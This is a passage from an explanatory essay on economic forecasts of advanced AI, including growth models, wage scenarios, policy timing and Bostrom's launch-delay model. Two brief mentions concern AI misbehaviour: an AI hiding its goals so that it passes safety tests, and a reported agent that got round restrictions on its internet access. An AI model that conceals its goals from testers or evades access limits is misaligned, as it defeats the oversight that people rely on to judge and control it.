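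Growth could also be fast without any new ideas, if AI workers were cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and estimate that matching one worker would cost about $15,000. An economy that invested 20% of its output would then grow by about 30% a year. If the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations per second, the figure Kurzweil used in 2005, a worker costs $150,000 and the same formula gives growth of only about 6%. Since the price of computing halves about every two and a half years, the higher estimate of the brain's speed would delay 30% growth by roughly eight years.

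These costs do not include robots. At the time of the estimates, all the computer hardware in the world could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labor force.

Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work, and they report that Davidson put the chance at 30%. Elsewhere in their paper, they give even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen. Their two estimates are consistent only if they are almost certain that the automation will happen.

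Other economists are much more sceptical. In a survey that Davidson cites, every expert was at least 90% confident that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average to 2100. But the survey didn't ask about AI or explosive growth, so the respondents may not have considered either.

### When a tenth of the work still needs people

Suppose producing one unit of anything takes ten one-hour tasks, and machines learn to do nine of them instantly and for free. If the tenth still takes a person an hour, ten hours of human work now produce ten units instead of one. Output can rise at most tenfold, the same limit as in Thorstad's example of automated research. Even this gain requires everybody to move into the tenth task. If that task is nursing, and accountants and drivers can't retrain as nurses, output rises by less.

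Tenfold is the limit only if people need the ten tasks in fixed proportions. In practice they can buy more of whatever has become cheap, for example by watching more films and having fewer haircuts. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for the gain, rearranged, is:

increase in output = (1 ÷ *f*)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

Here *f* is the share of tasks that still need people, and σ, the *elasticity of substitution*, measures how easily one task's output can replace another's. When σ is 0, the outputs must be combined in fixed proportions.

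| Share of tasks left to people | σ = 0 | σ = 1/3 | σ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 32 times | 100 times |
| 5% | 20 times | 89 times | 400 times |

Erdil and Besiroglu think σ is probably at least 0.45, which would allow very large gains. But that figure comes from estimates of how easily capital replaces labor in today's economy, and replacing one task with another could be harder. The formula also assumes unlimited machine work on every automated task.

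The growth rate depends on how long the gain takes as well as on its size. A tenfold increase in output means growth of 30% a year if it takes just under nine years, but only 8% a year if it takes thirty. Slow adoption could therefore prevent explosive growth without reducing the final gain.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider each of the other obstacles unlikely to block explosive growth by itself. On physical capital, they point out that China has sustained growth of about 10% a year, so reaching 30% would mean tripling a rate that a large country has already achieved. The Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use, and people have built on only 1.5% of its habitable land. Even if every resource had to grow in step with output, there would be enough land for output to grow nearly seventyfold, which would take about 16 years at 30% a year.

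Their case on regulation is weaker. They expect the rewards of AI to be so great that governments will find it hard to hold back, and they cite England's failure to keep its textile machinery secret during the Industrial Revolution. But England was trying to stop other countries from getting its machines. A government can more easily keep robots out of its own country's hospitals, because it licenses those hospitals.

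People still pay to watch human chess players, although computers play better. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that people would similarly prefer a human for 5% to 10% of today's tasks. By their formula, output could still increase enormously.

Several obstacles could together be a serious barrier to explosive growth, even if each alone is unlikely to block it. If there were five, each with an independent 15% chance of blocking it, the chance that none did would be 0.85⁵, or 44%. But the obstacles aren't independent, because very capable AI could help to get round most of them, so the true chance that none blocks growth would be higher than 44%.

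### Nordhaus's tests and Acemoglu's estimate

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus ran six tests on American data to look for signs that very fast growth was already on its way. Most of the data ended between 2012 and 2015. In his model, growth eventually becomes explosive if computers and software can replace other inputs easily enough for the elasticity of substitution (σ) to exceed 1. Otherwise, labor and materials hold the economy back, and better computers eventually make almost no difference.

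| Sign of approaching explosive growth | What he found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labor easily (σ above 1) | σ close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | It peaked in the 1950s | Negative |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Weakly positive |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Capital fell slowly relative to output | Negative |
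| Computers, software and similar assets are a rising share of capital | Yes, but slowly | Weakly positive |
| Statistics are hiding fast growth | No sign of it in industries that use computers | Negative |

Nordhaus concluded that the Singularity was not near. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of all income. At the recent rate of increase, capital's share would reach that level in about 2100. The last positive test implied a date more than a century away.

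The tests are good evidence that explosive growth had not begun by 2015. They are less useful for estimating when it might begin, because Nordhaus extended his trends in straight lines, although his own theory predicts that they will bend upwards. In one of his simulations, growth exceeds the chart's range after about seventy years. The old data also can't show how easily future machines will replace people, because his estimate of σ comes from a time when computers couldn't write a report or a program.

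Daron Acemoglu, another Nobel Prize-winning economist, made a forecast for only ten years. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he multiplied the share of work that AI would take over or assist by the average saving in cost:

20% of tasks exposed to AI × 23% of those worth automating within ten years × 14.4% average saving ≈ 0.66%

This is the total gain in productivity over the decade, or less than 0.1% a year. The calculation is a sound way to estimate a small change, but it assumes AI with the abilities it had in about 2023. If AI became cheap enough to use for all the exposed tasks and the saving doubled, the gain would be nearly 6%. Acemoglu also left out the possibility of AI speeding up science, which is the main source of growth in the explosive models. His figure is therefore a forecast for a world where HLMI is still far off.

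### Wages and the race with capital

Fast growth need not raise wages. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into small tasks and assumes that machines take them over in order of difficulty. Automation crowds people into the remaining tasks, which lowers wages. But investment in more machines makes everything else plentiful, which raises the value of the remaining human work and so raises wages. Whether wages rise or fall depends on whether investment outpaces automation.

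Their equations and starting values give the figures below, where 100 is the level at the start.

| Tasks automated | Capital | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 80% | 100 | 131 | 44 |
| 80% | 300 | 271 | 191 |
| 100% | 300 | 346 | 36 |

If machines take over 80% of tasks while the stock of machines stays the same, wages fall by more than half, even though the economy is 31% larger. If the stock of machines has tripled by then, wages nearly double. Once every task is automated, more investment doesn't raise wages, because they can't exceed the cost of a machine that does the same work, as Bostrom had argued.

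Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

- Business as usual: 1% of the remaining tasks become automatable each year. Output grows by about 2% a year and wages rise indefinitely.
- Full automation in 20 years: wages rise slightly, then collapse before the end. Growth eventually reaches 18% a year.
- Full automation in five years: wages collapse after about three years.
- A burst of automation that leaves many hard tasks: wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once capital has caught up.

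*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) points out in a summary of these scenarios that wages can fall even if full automation never comes. A late date for full automation of labor (FAOL), such as the 2098 in the last AI Impacts survey, is therefore little reassurance about wages.

Wages don't collapse in every version of the model. The basic version holds productivity constant, but when Korinek and Suh let machines do research too, the extra productivity raises wages along with the return on capital. Wages can also keep growing if society reserves enough jobs, such as priest and judge, for people. But a shortage of something nobody can make, such as minerals, makes the outlook worse. In the business-as-usual scenario, such a shortage is enough to make wages peak after about ten years.

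In Nordhaus's simulation, by contrast, wage growth reaches 200% a year, although labor's share of income shrinks towards zero. Wages rise because Nordhaus assumes that machines never become perfect substitutes for people, so each worker becomes more valuable as the machines improve. Korinek and Suh assume that machines eventually do everything people can. Their assumption is closer to AI Impacts' definition of HLMI, except for work where customers want a human.

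In both models, as in Bostrom's account, nearly all income would go to the owners of capital. Kurzweil's minimum income would be one way to share it.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that any of this will happen quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. A laboratory can invent a method in months, but companies then need time to turn it into products, and people and institutions need time to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

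Sarma and colleagues add that workers or the public may resist the change. Adoption can also make a company less productive at first, because it spends money on training and reorganisation before it sees any benefit. Economists call this the *productivity J-curve*, because productivity dips before it rises.

One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with earlier technologies is that those were tools people had to learn to use. An AI that could do a whole office job might join a company as a new employee does, reading the same documents and answering the same emails. New companies could also use AI from the start and take customers from slower rivals. These are good arguments about HLMI, but they apply much less to AI that still needs a person to check its work. They also don't apply where the law requires a person to take responsibility, as when a doctor signs a prescription. The comparison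 is therefore a better guide to the next few years than to what would follow HLMI.

### What the evidence of 2026 fits

| Theory | What it implies for 2026 |
|---|---|
| Explosive growth (Davidson; Erdil and Besiroglu) | No explosion yet, since people still do most tasks |
| Nordhaus | Slow growth in the shares of capital and information technology |
| Acemoglu | Extra productivity too small to see in national statistics |
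| Korinek and Suh | Falling pay or employment where automation outruns investment, and gains elsewhere |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Adoption and output well behind what AI can do |

Slow growth today is weak evidence for or against an explosion later, because every theory in the table predicts slow growth at this stage. Erdil and Besiroglu show that if machines take over tasks at a steady rate, most of the growth comes near the end, when the last bottlenecks disappear.

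On the same Census question, the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that rate, half of firms would use AI in a little under five years. That is faster than electricity spread through factories, but a firm counts as a user whether AI writes a few emails or does most of its work. The figures therefore fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view, though they don't rule out faster change inside firms that already use AI.

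AI may hurt young workers first. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Korinek and Suh expect this kind of uneven effect when machines can do some people's tasks but not others'. It could also explain how AI can affect jobs without raising total unemployment, if companies keep experienced staff and hire fewer beginners.

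The cause is disputed. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies, which employ many young people in exposed jobs, were cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic, so the gap might have opened without AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson and his colleagues tried to remove such effects by comparing jobs within the same firm. This accounts for a shock that affects the whole firm equally, but not for one that makes it stop hiring junior programmers in particular, and firms that are short of money often cut junior hiring first.

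Programming is the clearest example of a bottleneck. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

If a release needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, these figures fit together when coding was originally about 36% of the work:

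1 ÷ (0.36 ÷ 2.8 + 0.64) ≈ 1.3

If coding took no effort at all, releases would then rise by only 56%, since people would still have to decide what to build, test it and fix what went wrong. The calculation is rough because 180% is the top of a range and extra code isn't always useful. An AI that could also do the testing would remove part of this bottleneck, but people would have no more time to use the software, and that limit may be why downloads have lagged.

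## How arrival dates are used to decide what to do

A government that wants to be ready for HLMI has to decide when to start preparing. Suppose it needs eight years to train inspectors and build secure laboratories for testing advanced AI. Suppose it also estimates a 20% chance that HLMI will arrive within eight years, by 2034, and, like the latest AI Impacts survey, a 50% chance by 2042.

If officials treat 2042 as the arrival date, they can start the programme in 2034 and expect to finish just in time, but there is a 50% chance that HLMI will arrive before they finish. If they start now, that chance is 20%. To compare the two plans, suppose the programme costs 5 units and prevents 100 units of harm if it is ready when HLMI arrives.

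| Plan | Average spending | Chance of being late | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | 5 | 20% | 20 | 25 |
| Start in 2034 | 4 | 50% | 50 | 54 |

The second plan costs 4 on average because there is a 20% chance that HLMI arrives first and the programme never starts.

Officials could also wait just one year. Between 2034 and 2042 the chance that HLMI has arrived rises by 30 points, or 3.75 points a year if it rises steadily. A year's delay therefore adds 3.75 units to the expected harm, and saves a year's interest on 5 units, which is 0.15 at 3%. The government should start now if:

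chance that HLMI arrives in the ninth year × harm prevented > saving from waiting a year

This rule doesn't use the median. It also leaves out the 20% chance of HLMI arriving within eight years, because the programme would be too late in those cases even if it started today. That 20% chance does matter for quicker measures. Suppose some rougher safeguards take two years to prepare and prevent half the harm, and HLMI has a 4% chance of arriving in those two years. The safeguards would help in the remaining 16% of cases, so they are worth 0.16 × 50, or 8 units, in the period before the full programme is ready. Another forecaster might have the same median of 2042 but see only a 2% chance of HLMI by 2034. For her, the safeguards would be worth at most 1 unit over the same period.

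The median is more useful for decisions whose benefits come gradually. A student choosing a forty-year career wants to know roughly how many of those years will come before HLMI, and the chance that it arrives in the first eight is a poor guide to that.

### Starting early and waiting

Müller and Bostrom argued for studying superintelligence early because they thought it was probably only decades away and quite possibly bad for humanity. Their argument also works only if the research takes a long time and can achieve something before anyone knows how the machines will work.

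If the research does take a long time, their conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact dates. Their median respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2022, ten years after the poll began, and a 50% chance by 2040, which implies that the probability rises by about two percentage points a year between those dates. Even if the true increase were a tenth of that, a few researchers' salaries would be a small price for reducing the chance of a catastrophe.

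It is less clear that early research can achieve much. The same respondents chose cognitive science more often than artificial neural networks as a route to HLMI, so researchers who had designed safeguards for the favourite approach might have wasted much of their work. This is a reason to begin with work that doesn't depend on a particular design.

The case for waiting is stronger when arrival looks distant. If HLMI had only a 0.1% chance of arriving in the ninth year, delaying the government's programme by a year would add 0.1 units to the expected harm and save 0.15. Sarma and colleagues also point out that premature regulation can favour large companies over start-ups, hold back defensive uses of AI and discourage research, and that nobody will ever be able to count how much research was lost. They add that anyone can defend almost any precaution by appealing to a small chance of catastrophe.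 The rule above partly guards against this by requiring an estimate of how much harm the precaution would prevent.

### Bostrom's model of the best launch date

Bostrom's 2014 book was mainly about what people should do before superintelligence arrives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people should want it to arrive, considering only the interests of those alive today. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure ageing and disease.

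In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If a launch succeeds, everyone's risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. When *x* is the chance of failure, launching now raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%

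This startling figure depends on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

The simplest model allows only two choices, to launch now or never. Bostrom then lets people wait while researchers make the technology safer. Waiting costs existing people a 2.5% chance of death each year (1 in 40), and the best delay in years is:

(1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

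Here p₀ is the risk of catastrophe from launching today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ (1/40) and m₁ (1/1,400) are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is eight months. Waiting a full year would reduce the risk to 18% and raise the chance of success from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 2.5%, but deaths during that year would almost cancel out the gain.

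The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delays for a range of assumptions, including these:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
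| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The recommended delay is short when safety work is very fast, because it is soon done, and when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. But discounting can easily change the results for slow progress. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year justifies waiting 29 years instead of launching now. If the risk never falls, they should never launch. Bostrom concludes that discounting rarely produces very long delays unless the rate is quite high, but in his tables this holds only when safety work is fairly quick.

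### A pause after AGI exists

In a fuller model, Bostrom divides the wait into the time until AGI is technically ready and a deliberate pause before anyone deploys it widely. He tries arrival dates 0, 5, 10 and 20 years away. He assumes that safety work goes fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can test the real system and use it in their work. Progress would be very fast for weeks or months, fast for about another year, and then slower.

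On these assumptions, the best pause often lasts months or a few years. Hurrying towards AGI can be worthwhile, because it brings forward the period when safety research is most productive. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on the assumed burst of safety progress, for which he has no measurements.

He also models a case in which nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and researchers keep testing it as they make it safer. The system's chance of failing each test equals its risk of causing catastrophe, so passing one test does little to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk but is good evidence against a 95% risk. The best plan is then to follow a rule for responding to test results instead of fixing a launch date in advance. But a system clever enough to hide its goals, as Bostrom feared in 2014, might pass every test, however dangerous it was.

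Better medicine would weaken the case for developing superintelligence quickly. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years, without AGI. They might then sensibly wait fifty years for superintelligence, with a lower risk of dying during the wait than a ten-year wait carries today. Kurzweil's longevity escape velocity, which he expects by 2035, would have a similar effect if it came before superintelligence.

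### Objections to counting only existing people

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, who were central to his own earlier work. Bostrom acknowledges this and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. Häggström replies that Bostrom is still responsible for choosing which analysis to publish first. He also complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

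Existing people also care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Suppose that each person values humanity's survival as much as *V* extra years of life, and that humanity would survive without superintelligence. The condition for launching now becomes:

(1 − x) × (1,400 + V) > 40 + V

The highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 49% if *V* is 1,400, and to 9% if *V* is 14,000. The 97% figure therefore depends on assuming that people don't care whether humanity continues after them.

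In the online discussion of the paper, a critic argued that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to gamble everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't think this view is right all things considered, but that it could be part of a more plausible one. He added that governments spend far more on current citizens than on people who might exist in the distant future. That is true, but spending less on future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

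Bostrom acknowledges that the risk could also represent the expected share of people who die. By the same calculation, killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would slightly increase average life expectancy (0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years). This meets the model's criterion, but few people would accept it.

Even when future generations are counted, it can make sense to launch superintelligence before it is perfectly safe, because humanity faces other dangers in the meantime. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs those dangers against the risk of launching and finds that humanity could rationally accept a launch risk of a few percent. People who cared only about their own survival would accept a higher risk.

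Critics also worried that readers would miss Bostrom's qualifications. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarised the paper under a heading that ended "so we should go for it", although he did mention the case for slowing down at the very end. As a co-founder of Anthropic, Clark is close to the decision about whether to slow down.

### The argument over pace in 2026

Häggström also criticised Anthropic's Dario Amodei for insisting in an earlier essay that pushing AI forward was the only option. In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. He wanted an extra year or two. An employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, also called for a slower pace.

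In Bostrom's model, if the risk of launching today is 20%, a one-year delay has to reduce it to about 18%, and a two-year delay to about 16%, to make up for the deaths in the meantime. Anyone who also cares about future generations should accept a delay that reduces the risk by less.

A delay also has to be practical. Bostrom thinks the least dangerous kind is for the leading company to pause while it is ahead, since this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he estimated the leader's advantage at a few months, so no company could create a delay of a year or two alone. This supports Amodei's call for coordination. Bostrom also warns that a government ban might exempt the military, become permanent, or let better chips and algorithms accumulate and cause a sudden jump in capability when it ends.

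Other leaders disagreed about whether coordination was necessary. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg implied it was not, citing his own company's delay. Relying on each company's judgement works less well when companies expect rivals to overtake them if they wait. The Associated Press's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) reports that President Trump also rejected a slowdown, and that he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

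OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September because an agent had got round restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The pause is closer to Bostrom's rule for responding to evidence than to a pause based on a forecast date.

A one-year delay would roughly double the time left to prepare if a superhuman AI researcher is about a year away, as the AI Futures team has expected since November. It would add only about a sixteenth if HLMI is expected in 2042. Earlier dates therefore make a delay more valuable but leave less time to negotiate one.

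### Forecasts that change the date

Forecasts can also affect what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target. Chip companies used it in their shared plans, and each knew it would fall behind the others if it missed the target. Gordon Moore called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

An early date for AGI could similarly attract money and researchers and so bring the date forward. Suppose that investors expect AGI in 2050, and that it would arrive in 2040 if nobody published a new forecast. Suppose also that each year by which a new forecast is earlier than 2050 brings arrival forward by 0.2 years. To be accurate, a published date *D* has to allow for its own effect:

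D = 2040 − 0.2 × (2050 − D), so D = 2037.5

Nobody has measured this effect for AI, and the 0.2 is invented. But the example shows that a forecast could come true partly because people believed it, so its success would be weaker evidence of the forecaster's skill.

Publishing a forecast can also make it less likely to come true. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 if nobody slows development and a 20% chance if governments do, and publishing the forecast makes a slowdown 50% likely. The overall chance is then 40%. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, the forecaster may have been wrong, or governments may have slowed development because of the forecast.

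This makes it hard to use forecasts that assume no disruption, as the HLMI surveys do, or no deliberate slowdown, as the AI Futures team does. They are useful for judging how urgent a slowdown is, because they describe what would happen without one. But an official planning for unemployment needs an overall probability that accounts for the chance that governments or companies slow development.

### What officials need from forecasters

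Sarma and colleagues consider the general movement towards earlier dates a robust signal, but any particular date a weak one. They recommend using forecasts the way military planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan because it is plausible and would be very serious, without first agreeing on how likely it is. This approach is sensible for deciding which scenarios to consider, but officials still need rough probabilities to divide a budget between them.

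Their most useful criticism is that officials can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether any particular action would change it. Forecasters should therefore estimate the event's probability under different policies. If a serious AI accident had a 20% chance without compulsory testing and a 12% chance with it, officials could compare the cost of testing with an eight-percentage-point reduction in risk. They can't make that comparison using the dates from expert surveys and forecasting panels.

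The review identifies several other gaps:

- Nobody has a well-tested model of how new AI abilities lead to changes in productivity and jobs.
- Annual assessments would be too slow if AI changed greatly within a year or two.
- The best evidence of how far AI has automated AI research is inside the companies. Sarma and colleagues want companies to record it in a standard form that they could share securely with regulators.
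- Forecasters need more questions that resolve within 6 to 24 months, so that officials can learn whose judgement to trust.

Some policy proposals separate decisions that depend on an arrival date from those that don't. Under these proposals, governments would fund research, technical staff and independent testing whatever date they expect. Security measures would take effect when a dangerous ability first appears, before a company sells it. Help for workers could begin once job losses are visible, but governments would need to set up the benefit and retraining systems years earlier.

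They are less consistent about what should make a government change its plans. In their summary, they recommend concrete triggers, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or substantially automating more than half of AI research. In a later chapter, they warn against treating such indicators as trip wires, because people dispute what the indicators mean when the time comes. By its own figures, Anthropic had passed the halfway mark in August 2026 if "substantially automated" includes work on which Claude collaborates, but not if Claude has to lead it. Officials could settle the definition in advance and still leave the response open, for example by agreeing to review their plans within a month.

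Sarma and colleagues also admit that many of their proposals would not be ready in time if the shortest forecasts are right. A government that takes those forecasts seriously has to spend some of its money on measures it can finish within a year or two, even if they are cruder than the ones it would choose with eight years to prepare.
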